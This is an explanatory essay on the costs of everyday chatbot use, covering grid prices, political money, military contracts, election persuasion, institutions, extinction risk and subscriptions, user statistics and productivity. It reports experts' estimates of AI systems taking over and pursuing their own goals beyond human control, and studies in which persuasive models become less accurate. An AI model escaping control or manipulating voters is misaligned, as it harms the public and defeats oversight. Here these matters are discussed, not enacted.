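Customers pay for a power company's lines and power stations, and regulators decide how much each group of customers pays. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each. New data centres then use another 2.5 billion. If the grid has spare capacity and its costs barely rise, the price falls to about 8 cents. If it needs $500 million a year of new equipment and everyone pays the same rate, the price rises to 12 cents, and a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $200 more. If the data centres have to pay for the new equipment themselves, households still pay 10 cents and the data centres pay 20.

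The IEA finds that steady new demand can lower electricity prices where there is a surplus and raise them where supply is tight, and that policymakers ultimately decide who pays. Data centres are a difficult case because they grow faster than power stations can be built, and their developers often request bigger connections than the sites use at first. If a planned data centre never opens, other customers may have to pay for the power lines built to serve it.

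Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices tended to rise less in US states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024. However, most of that period came before the AI building boom, and many grids still had spare capacity then.

The grid run by PJM, which serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, has little spare capacity left. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when demand peaks. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the next year. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that the total bill would have been $9.3 billion lower without existing and expected data centres. That is about $140 for each person in the region, although businesses pay much of it. The households around Baltimore in Watts's example are on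 this grid.

Making data centres pay for their own cables doesn't prevent that kind of increase. Every power station that wins in the auction, including those older than the data centres, gets the same price, so extra demand raises the price of existing capacity for everyone. This is why JLARC could find in 2024 that Virginia's data centres were paying the full cost of their electricity service, as the Fredericksburg Free Press reported, and still warn that their growth could add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly bill by 2040.

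Regulators can limit some of the damage. In November 2025, Virginia's regulators approved separate rates for the largest customers, who must commit to minimum payments for 14 years even if they use less power than planned. Washington's governor wants to forbid data centres from raising other customers' bills, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. Such a ban would be hard to enforce in a region with a shared power market. The critics are right about bills in parts of the eastern United States, but that doesn't mean they are right everywhere.

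### Political donations

The $25 million donation that Bartz objects to came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave it to the pro-Trump fund MAGA Inc. in 2025. Opposition to the donation later helped start QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started with over $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules.

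Critics worry that such money buys policy. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge states' AI laws in court, and OpenAI had lobbied for federal rules that would override those laws. But Trump had favoured light regulation of AI since his first week back in office, months before Brockman's donation, so the money may have rewarded a policy instead of buying it. The industry has also lost in Congress, where the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

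The donations may still do harm. A candidate who expects a hostile advertising campaign may drop a bill before anyone votes on it, and researchers would struggle to measure that. It is fair to count AI money as a threat to democratic decisions, but its effect so far is uncertain. The problem also existed long before AI, since oil companies and banks have long made similar donations.

### The Pentagon contract

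In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label Anthropic challenged in court. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

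OpenAI said that its contract ruled out the same two uses. Critics replied that the contract allowed all lawful purposes and mostly restated existing law. Sam Altman admitted that the deal was rushed and looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. By September, the Pentagon was giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok, according to Fortune.

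The argument about lawful use matters because American agencies can legally buy people's location records and browsing histories from data brokers. Until recently, nobody had enough staff to read such records for millions of people. A model can do it cheaply, so a law that was tolerable when surveillance was slow might now permit far more than lawmakers imagined. This is a strong reason to tighten the law.

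There is also a democratic case against Anthropic's position, since an elected government answers to voters for how it runs the military and a software company doesn't. Many people who were glad that Anthropic refused might object if another company refused to support a war they thought was just. But a company is free to decline a contract, and the government could have bought from someone else without trying to punish Anthropic.

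### Deepfakes and persuasion in elections

Before the 2024 elections, many people expected deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, video or audio) to mislead voters on a large scale. In one alarming case, a fake recording in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote circulated two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023. His party lost, though nobody has shown that the recording was the reason.

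In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world. In half of them nobody meant to deceive, such as when campaigns used AI to translate speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI, by editing a video or giving a real one a false caption. Their sample came from cases that journalists had noticed, so it could have missed fakes that worked too well to be caught. AI generators have also improved a lot since 2024.

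Conversations with chatbots may be a bigger danger to elections than fake video. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans chat with a model that argued for one of the two 2024 presidential candidates. The model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. In Canada and Poland, similar chats moved voters who opposed the model's candidate by about 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

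The people in these experiments were paid to have the conversation. A real campaign would have to get undecided voters to talk politics with its chatbot, and most would rather not. But a company whose chatbot already has a billion users wouldn't have that problem. Nobody has shown that such a company has biased its chatbot's answers enough to swing an election, but outsiders would have trouble detecting a small bias.

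### Hartzog and Silbey on institutions

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, make a broader argument. They think that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press, even if everyone uses it as intended. It goes roughly like this:

1. An institution is more than the results it delivers. It depends on experts who train their successors, on people with clear roles who answer for decisions, and on public trust.
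2. AI weakens expertise. When it is right, staff stop practising their skills, and when it is wrong, they spend their time repairing its mistakes.
3. AI cuts short the process of deciding. A rule inside a model is hard to see or contest, and a model won't risk its job to object to a bad order.
4. AI isolates people, who ask a machine instead of a colleague and get less practice at handling disagreement.
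5. Safeguards won't hold, because managers want to save money and tired people take shortcuts.
6. An institution that loses its expertise, its accountability and its shared purpose can't adapt, so the public stops trusting it and it fails.

The example given for step 3 is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and didn't pass it on. If software replaces everyone in roles like his, there is no longer a person who might refuse.

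The evidence for step 2 is fairly good for trainees, who learned less in the trials described earlier when a chatbot did the work for them. It is poor for experienced staff, because Hartzog and Silbey cite the survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, which relied on workers' own impressions. For step 4 they cite a survey about "workslop", careless AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. About half the recipients thought the sender less capable, and 42% thought them less trustworthy. This is evidence that people resent bad work, but not that AI isolates colleagues who use it well.

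In 2025 ProPublica examined a tool that a member of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, had built to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The model read only the first few pages of each contract, and it valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The tool's author told ProPublica that he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output. Here a crude program stood in for people who understood the hospitals, which is the failure that Hartzog and Silbey predict.

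Hartzog and Silbey also mention the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused some 30,000 parents of benefit fraud. It used risk-scoring software, not a chatbot. The software sped up a harsh policy under which officials demanded full repayment for small errors, and for years the courts allowed this. Hartzog and Silbey's article covers generative AI, facial recognition and automated decisions together, so some of its worst examples are not evidence against everyday chatbot use.

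The effects of ordinary office use look much less dramatic. In 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In the Department for Business and Trade's own trial, people wrote summaries faster but did spreadsheet work more slowly and less well, and the department found no solid evidence that productivity had improved. These trials don't give AI's promoters much support either, and a few months is too short to reveal a slow loss of skill.

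Steps 2 and 3 describe real risks, but nothing yet supports step 6. Courts and newspapers have survived the adoption of many technologies, and an agency can require a named official to give reasons for each decision. Hartzog and Silbey answer that such rules get weakened under pressure. That often happens, but it's a prediction about how managers will behave, and it will hold for some agencies more than others.

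### Imperfect help or no help

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with idealised institutions instead of real ones, according to the law professor Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both articles for Jotwell. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the choice is between imperfect help from a chatbot and no help at all. Perlman disclosed that Claude had helped to draft his reply, but that doesn't weaken his argument.

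There is a good case for using generative AI to help people with legal problems. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that poor Americans got too little help, or none, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant who can't understand an eviction notice may gain a great deal from a chatbot that explains it plainly and lists the deadlines. But wrong advice can be worse than none. In 2024 The Markup found that New York City's official chatbot was telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. A public body that offers such a service should test it first and give people a way to reach a human.

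Horwitz has a different doubt about the thesis. He thinks that people inside newspapers and universities had stopped respecting their institutions' roles and rules long before ChatGPT, and he compares AI to an accelerant poured on a burning house. On his reading, Perlman wants an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while Hartzog and Silbey consider the loss so great and permanent that society shouldn't risk it. The two sides would still disagree even if both accepted every study.

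### Blaming the tool, its owners or the law

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that responsibility for harms like these lies mainly with companies and governments. They think shaming individual users is usually unfair and can backfire, because public attention is limited and talk of personal virtue crowds out talk of laws. They don't excuse misuse, and they respect people who choose not to use AI. The crowding out is plausible, but their evidence for it comes from debates about climate change, and many people boycott a product and campaign for a law at the same time.

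Policy changes could clearly address much of the harm to public money without altering chatbots. A legislature can repeal a tax exemption, and a regulator can change who pays for a power line. Congress could also forbid agencies to buy Americans' location records, regardless of which company supplies the model used to analyze them.

Hartzog and Silbey reject this view for institutions, arguing that AI is not a neutral tool in the wrong hands. They have a point about skills and accountability. A publicly owned chatbot that ran on wind power could still leave a benefits office with nobody who can explain why it refused a claim.

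## Catastrophic risk as a cost of everyday use

Critics who give human extinction as a reason not to use a chatbot are mostly worried about what subscriptions fund, rather than the direct effects of asking for a packing list. Companies spend some of their subscription revenue on building stronger models. Eventually one of them might build a model that helps a terrorist design a virus, or one that people can no longer control. On this view, each subscription makes such a model slightly more likely, or brings it slightly closer.

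The argument could fail because the models may never become that dangerous, or because a well-funded company may build them just as fast whether or not one more person subscribes.

### What experts expect

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique that companies use to train chatbots on people's feedback, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview from November, he describes an AI takeover in the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year, unless companies slow down. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when even the American president couldn't stop them. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would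 die.

Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano said he wants companies to stop improving their training methods until they can keep thieves out, and admitted that few people share this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

But others share his worry about the risk. In September Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes much further and expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence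 with today's methods, a position Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues set out in *The Problem* (2025).

These numbers are personal judgements, and the same person's estimate can vary. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton giving a 10% chance over 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% on another.

The sceptics disagree with each other too. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks superintelligence is many inventions away. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change, which leaves time to build defences.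 They call society's resilience the most neglected of these.

Christiano says that hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month helped change his mind. But a computer can check a proof, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is a good reason to doubt Christiano's timing but a weaker reason to doubt the danger altogether, because the models keep getting better and the researchers plan to repeat the test.

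Newport's confidence seems too high. The philosopher Dan Williams, himself a sceptic, points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that some people who expect superintelligence soon are AI pioneers or have impressive forecasting records.

Luccioni and LaCroix suspect that talk of extinction is marketing. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but lawyers put every conceivable risk into a share prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence for or against that suspicion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the document closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger to look like a normal company. If he's right, the company doesn't think that talk of extinction helps it sell shares.

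### Expected deaths from one subscription

To compare this risk with the other costs, we can multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill, and then work out one subscriber's part:

Expected deaths = (fee ÷ industry revenue) × (added chance of catastrophe from a year of the industry's work) × (lives at stake) × (share of the fee that speeds development)

OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, which is $68 billion a year. Together, the two companies make about $120 billion a year. This total excludes Google, xAI and the Chinese companies. If their AI revenue doubled it, every result below would halve.

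A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is two billionths of $120 billion. Two billionths of the eight billion people alive is 16 people. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the expected deaths from a year's subscription are therefore 16 multiplied by the added chance of catastrophe and by the share of the fee that speeds development.

Nobody has measured either of those. The table tries several values, and prices each death at $1 million, far less than American agencies use.

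| Added chance from a year's work | Share of the fee that speeds development | Expected deaths per subscription | Cost at $1 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 1.6 | $1.6 million |
| 10% | 1% | 0.016 | $16,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0016 | $1,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.000016 | $16 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.000000016 | 1.6 cents |
| 0 | Any | 0 | $0 |

The climate cost of 30 short answers a day was 28 cents a year. The catastrophe cost is more than 5,000 times that in the third row and a small fraction of the climate cost in the fifth. For Newport it would be roughly nothing. The two costs are equal when the two unknowns, the added chance and the share, multiply to about one in 57 million, for instance when the added chance is one in a million and the share is 1.75%.

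The first row's figure of 1.6 deaths per ChatGPT subscription is implausible because it assumes that every dollar of fees speeds development in full proportion. The arithmetic itself is consistent. Revenue of $120 billion equals 500 million subscriptions, which at 1.6 deaths each would cause 800 million deaths, or 10% of a population of eight billion.

Another problem with putting Christiano's 10% into the formula is that he was estimating the chance of a takeover during the next year, which depends partly on work companies have already done. The formula requires the risk that a further year of work adds. If the industry paused for a year, some of the danger might disappear because researchers used the time to make AI safer, but some might only be delayed by a year.

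Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI eventually kills everyone, whatever anyone does, and that a subscription only brings the date forward by two billionths of a year, or about 0.06 seconds. Across eight billion people, that comes to 16 years of life, and 10% of that is 1.6 years. The first row of the table gives 1.6 deaths, which would be a loss of 64 years if each person had 40 years left. On these assumptions, bringing a catastrophe forward is about one-fortieth as bad as causing one that would otherwise never have happened.

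The formula also counts only the harm from faster development. If stronger AI would cure diseases, a delay costs lives as well.

### How much of the fee matters

Another $240 won't speed up a company that already has more money than it can usefully spend. OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Forlini's source. Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion. Such a company could replace the revenue from a lost subscriber by selling a few more shares. Existing shareholders would own slightly less of the company, and research would continue as before.

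On the other hand, investors hand over that money because they expect customers to pay. In a reply to *Cancelling GPT subscription*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people trying to do as much good as they can), one commenter points out that investors would lose interest if everyone used the free version. A subscriber's real contribution is therefore a small part of the proof that AI can make money.

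Events in late 2026 support that reply. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing for about two months, which Forlini thinks could be one reason the company was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. When newspapers reported the slowdown, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% in a day.

The effect could even be larger than the fee. Anthropic's share sale raised about $1.20 for each dollar of its annualised revenue. If every extra dollar from customers had attracted that much from investors, a $240 subscription would have brought in another $286, and the share in the formula could be above 100%. But this ratio is an average, and investors who value a company at $1.5 trillion are paying mostly for growth they expect years from now, so one customer won't change their decisions.

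Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It can't pay for that from its present cash, so what customers pay over the next several years will matter even if this month's fees don't. I would guess that the share for an ordinary subscriber is well below 100% but above zero, a range that unfortunately still covers most of the table.

Using the free version as much as possible is unlikely to slow the industry down, even though free users pay no fee and each answer uses some of the company's computing. OpenAI told Fortune that its advertising business is "scaling rapidly", and adverts bring in revenue from free users. *Cancelling GPT subscription* also warns that a free user's conversations might be worth more to the company than $20 a month, because it can train on them. A large number of free users also looks good to investors. Someone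 who wants to avoid contributing should therefore use the free version less too, although a person who asks only occasional questions probably contributes less than a subscriber.

### Paying might lower the risk

The cases so far assume that the fee either adds to the danger or makes no difference. If the fee instead reduces the danger, the last term of the formula is negative and each subscription saves lives.

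AI companies do pay for safety research, and Anthropic's founders say they started the company for the sake of safety. A commenter on *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* suggests that, because venture capitalists want quick returns, a company with a steady income from customers might be able to act more cautiously. People who use the models also learn what the models can do, which is useful to voters and even more so to people who work on AI policy.

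The last of these is the most convincing, but it's a reason to use the tools, not to pay for them, except where the best models are only available to subscribers. The point about caution is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own filing. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic told investors it has to keep releasing new models to stay competitive, and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the company's plan is to have AI build better AI, and it says it will otherwise lose to its rivals, which is exactly the situation Christiano fears.

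If the risk is real, paying an AI company probably increases it slightly. Someone who thinks one company is much more careful than the others could reasonably disagree, since paying that company may help it take customers from a more reckless one.

### Very small chances of enormous losses

The third row of the table gave 0.0016 expected deaths per subscription. This figure represents a one in five trillion chance that a single subscription fee leads to the death of everyone on Earth.

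It is hard to base a decision on a chance that small. Aircraft engineers design for failures rarer than one in a billion flight hours, but they can test the parts and count the crashes. No test distinguishes a one in five trillion chance from one in five quadrillion, though the expected harm differs a thousandfold. If there is also a one in five trillion chance that the fee prevents a catastrophe, perhaps by paying for the experiment that reveals a dangerous flaw, the two cancel out. A slight change to either estimate then makes subscribing seem very harmful or very beneficial.

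Larger stakes make this worse. The table counts only people alive today. Some philosophers would also count everyone who might have lived later, and if that's ten quadrillion people, the fifth row rises from 1.6 cents to $20,000. A person could use the same method to justify almost any sacrifice to avoid almost any imaginable danger, as long as the danger is big enough. Most people take that as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, and they're right to be suspicious of advice that depends on it.

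In the first row of the table, each subscription has only a one in five billion chance of causing the catastrophe, but 500 million of them add up to 10%. If every subscriber ignored any chance below, say, one in a billion, they would together ignore a one in ten chance of human extinction. Whether each of them would then be to blame is a question about small contributions in general. Either way, the overall risk that Christiano describes isn't tiny, and a government that accepted his estimate would have strong reason to act on it.

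The formula is more useful to an individual for exposing assumptions than for making the decision. Someone who tells others to cancel their subscriptions because AI might kill everyone has to believe both that the risk is substantial and that subscription fees bring the catastrophe closer. For anyone who believes both, the small amount of electricity a prompt uses doesn't answer the extinction argument.

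### Cancelling, donating or carrying on

People who worry about extinction have been arguing about this online since OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in 2023. Many of them find chatbots very useful, which makes the argument more awkward.

*Cancelling GPT subscription* appeared in May 2024, just after OpenAI broke up the team that was supposed to work out how to control superhuman AI. Its author had stopped trusting the company and argued that extinction would be so great a loss that even a tiny chance of contributing to it might make paying OpenAI "by far the most horrific act many people" regularly commit. One reader replied that ChatGPT greatly increased their team's productivity and that their fee was very unlikely to speed anything up. Another pointed out that cancelling doesn't end one's support for OpenAI, because thousands of people in the supply chain of everything we buy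 have subscriptions too.

The author switched to Anthropic's Claude and promised to leave if Anthropic proved no better. A commenter in *What would stop you from paying for an LLM* pays none of the companies selling these models, arguing that they are all in the same unsafe race.

Guilt doesn't always depend on consequences. If a man recklessly caused the death of your family, escaped punishment and now ran the best restaurant in town, you probably wouldn't eat there, even though your absence would make no difference to anyone. Some people feel the same way about using chatbots, which makes sense if they are convinced that the companies are gambling with everyone's lives. But the companies are less like the restaurant owner because the feared catastrophe hasn't happened and the people running them mostly believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are making the world better.

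Others prefer to keep the subscription and offset it with donations. Ladish (2023), in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, planned to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years and decided to match it by giving $240 each to MIRI and to GovAI, which studies how to regulate AI. He thought it would be bad for the world if the people most concerned about AI gave up such useful tools. He admitted he had no principled reason for matching the fee dollar for dollar, but he thought donating was better than contributing to a harm and doing nothing, and that a public promise would show others he was serious.

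A commenter, TheoC, objected that safety research was short of ideas and talent more than money, so a dollar to OpenAI did more harm than a dollar to a charity could repair. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI replied to the post that his organisation was short of money. A commenter on *Cancelling GPT subscription* made a better version of TheoC's objection, arguing that a large foundation already funds the best projects, so small donors are left with the weaker ones.

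Some people object to offsetting in principle. To them, eating meat and then donating to an animal charity seems wrong because the donation doesn't help the animal that was eaten. This objection is much weaker for AI risk, because a subscription harms people only by raising the chance of a catastrophe. A donation that lowers that chance by the same amount leaves nobody worse off.

The right size for the donation depends on how much it would cost to cancel the risk AI adds, not on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose another $12 billion a year of safety work would cancel all the risk added by a $120 billion industry. That's ten cents per dollar of revenue, so a $240 subscription would need a donation of at most $24. Ladish's dollar-for-dollar rule would be right if it took the full $120 billion. Someone who accepts MIRI's position on today's methods might well believe that no amount of money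 can make AI safe, in which case no donation is large enough.

Neel Nanda, who researches how AI models work internally, used similar reasoning to argue that Ladish shouldn't worry about his subscription at all. A higher risk makes the fee more harmful, but it also makes Ladish's job in AI safety more valuable by the same proportion, so the job always matters far more than the fee. Nanda also thought tracking such small harms causes more stress than it's worth. TheoC answered that a small part of an enormous harm can still be large, and that one person's example can influence many others.

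Nanda has the better argument about where to put one's effort, at least for people who work on AI safety or give seriously to it. The argument doesn't show that the fee is harmless, and it is less useful to people who do neither. If they believe the risk is real, it is sensible to make a modest donation or cancel a subscription they hardly use. Peter Hartree was less patient with the idea and asked Ladish to suppose that his time was worth $500 an hour. At that rate, an hour spent thinking about it would have cost him more than the entire donation.

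## What the convenience and entertainment are worth

The ethical-use argument depends on the premise that people get mostly convenience and entertainment from generative AI. This premise is easier to check than most of the others because several companies have published statistics on what people type into their chatbots.

### What people ask chatbots

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI, used software to sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by subject. Practical guidance, writing and looking up information made up nearly 80% of the conversations. The 73% figure for use outside work that The Collegian's columnist cited also comes from this study. The sample excludes business accounts and anyone under 18, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*.

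Tutoring accounted for about 10% of messages, health and self-care for nearly 6%, and translation for 4.5%. Together these make up about a fifth of all use, and much of that could matter more than convenience. Generated pictures, fiction and games accounted for about 6%. Most of the rest was editing, how-to advice and looking up facts, which Deming, an economist who helped write the study, calls "ordinary help with ordinary problems".

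The pattern has changed only a little since then. By autumn 2026, practical advice was the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while writing had fallen to 21% and coding was at 4.6% (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). Pictures and other media had reached 7.8% (OpenAI, *From asking to doing*, 2026). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that these figures exclude company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so they understate technical work.

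People use Google's chatbots even less for paid work. *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) classed only 13.5% of about 10 million conversations from two weeks in April 2026 as work. Leisure made up 26.4%, education 20.7%, household tasks 11% and personal care 9%. The leisure category covers questions about films, games and hobbies, so much of it is people using a chatbot to plan their entertainment rather than being entertained by it.

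Iscenko and colleagues emphasise that Americans ask about government services almost 20 times as often as one would expect from the time they spend on them. They also note that about half of medical, legal, financial and government questions arrive outside office hours, when no clerk or doctor's receptionist would answer. This second figure is weaker evidence of unmet need than it sounds, because nine to five on weekdays covers only 40 of the week's 168 hours. If half the questions arrive in those 40 hours, people ask more of them per hour during office hours than at other times. A chatbot that answers at midnight is still useful to someone who works all day.

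A larger share of Claude's use is for work. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that 42% of conversations on Claude's website in early 2026 were personal and 12% were coursework. That leaves 46% for work. Anthropic (2026) reports that uses of Claude's website have become more varied as coding moves to the company's other products.

Researchers outside the companies have found a lot of serious use too. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, nearly 74,000 Americans agreed to share a year of ChatGPT conversations, and health was the biggest subject, at one conversation in ten. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that health also led personal use in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. However, people who volunteer their chats may not be typical users. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which relied on a public collection of chats, found that self-expression made up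 41% of non-work conversations, compared with 11% in OpenAI's own data.

The premise is roughly right about most messages and wrong about a large minority. We can't tell from a message's subject label whether the answer is merely convenient, because that depends on what the person could have done without it. Someone with a family doctor and someone with no doctor within 100 miles can type the same question and get very different benefits.

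### The price of a month without chatbots

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so the price doesn't show what chatbots are worth to them. Economists instead estimate consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay. One method is to ask people how much money they would accept to give the product up.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for one month for a payment. Each person got one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of people who refused each amount. The payment that half would refuse is the median value, and the area under the curve up to $500 gives the average.

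In March 2026 the average value per user was $124.50 a month and the median was $11.48. Multiplying the average by 12 months and 115 million adult users gives $172 billion a year. In July 2025 the average was $98 and the total was $116 billion. The latest update, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. Value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so all of the increase in the total over those months came from new users.

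Collis and Brynjolfsson earlier estimated the consumer surplus from AI at $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion of American revenue, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). But in a survey of 502 people in December 2024, half the users would apparently have given up every chatbot for a month for 52 cents or less.

The half of users who value chatbots most account for nearly all of the average value. In March 2026, the average value of a month of access was $124.50, but the median was $11.48. The lower half of users therefore contributes at most $5.74 to the average, or under 5%. About 12% of users would not give up access even for $500. If we count each of them at $500, they contribute $60, nearly half of the average. If everyone valued chatbots as the median user does, the total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion.

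The average is the right figure for calculating a total, and the total of $172 billion could be too low, since some people who refused $500 might have wanted much more. The median, $138 a year, is better for judging what a typical user would lose. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't support the claim that ordinary people can no longer manage without AI.

### Why stated values can mislead

Nobody in the survey had to give anything up. People often name different amounts when the choice is real, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list this as a limitation. Some people who refused $500 may not have taken the offer seriously. Others may have been thinking of their jobs, because nearly half the users had used AI for work and a month without it could have annoyed their employers.

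Habit can also raise the amount of money people would want in exchange for giving up a service. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. On average, those who left felt slightly better and afterwards asked for less money to stay away. They had evidently overestimated how much they would miss it. A similar trial with chatbots would test their value to users much better than another survey.

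People may also want a product mainly because others have it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* found that American students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their school, including themselves, lose it. A survey of what each student would accept makes TikTok look valuable, even though many of them would prefer a world without it. Similarly, a programmer who fears falling behind colleagues with AI tools could refuse a large payment to be the only one to give them up, but be glad if everyone had to stop.

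Generative AI saves job applicants time on cover letters, but if a student's letter gets her an interview, somebody else probably doesn't get one. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications on a freelancing website, where a carefully written letter used to be a sign of a good worker. Its model predicts that if AI makes letters useless as a signal, employers will choose worse, hiring the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

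Some of the surplus is still real, since nobody loses a job when someone gets a better recipe. But the $172 billion is what users say they would lose individually, and society as a whole might gain less. According to the paper, the estimate also leaves out pollution and other harms to people who don't use the product.

### How much time AI saves at work

Controlled trials don't rely on users' estimates of their own productivity, and the early ones mostly found large gains. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) and *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarise the best known: Noy and Zhang on writing; Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer support; Dell'Acqua and colleagues on consulting; and separate teams led by Peng and Cui on programming.

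| Study | Participants | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals doing short writing tasks | 40% less time and higher marks |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | About 5,200 customer-support staff | About 15% more problems solved per hour, 34% for novices |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | 25% faster on tasks that suited AI, but 19 percentage points less likely to be right on one that didn't |
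| Peng and colleagues | 95 programmers writing one small program | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 programmers at three companies | 26% more tasks finished |

These studies used models from 2024 or earlier. In several of them, the least experienced people gained the most, which makes sense if the AI mainly supplies knowledge that experts already have.

The first trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got the opposite result. METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude models from early 2025, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

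The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent part of their time checking and correcting its work.

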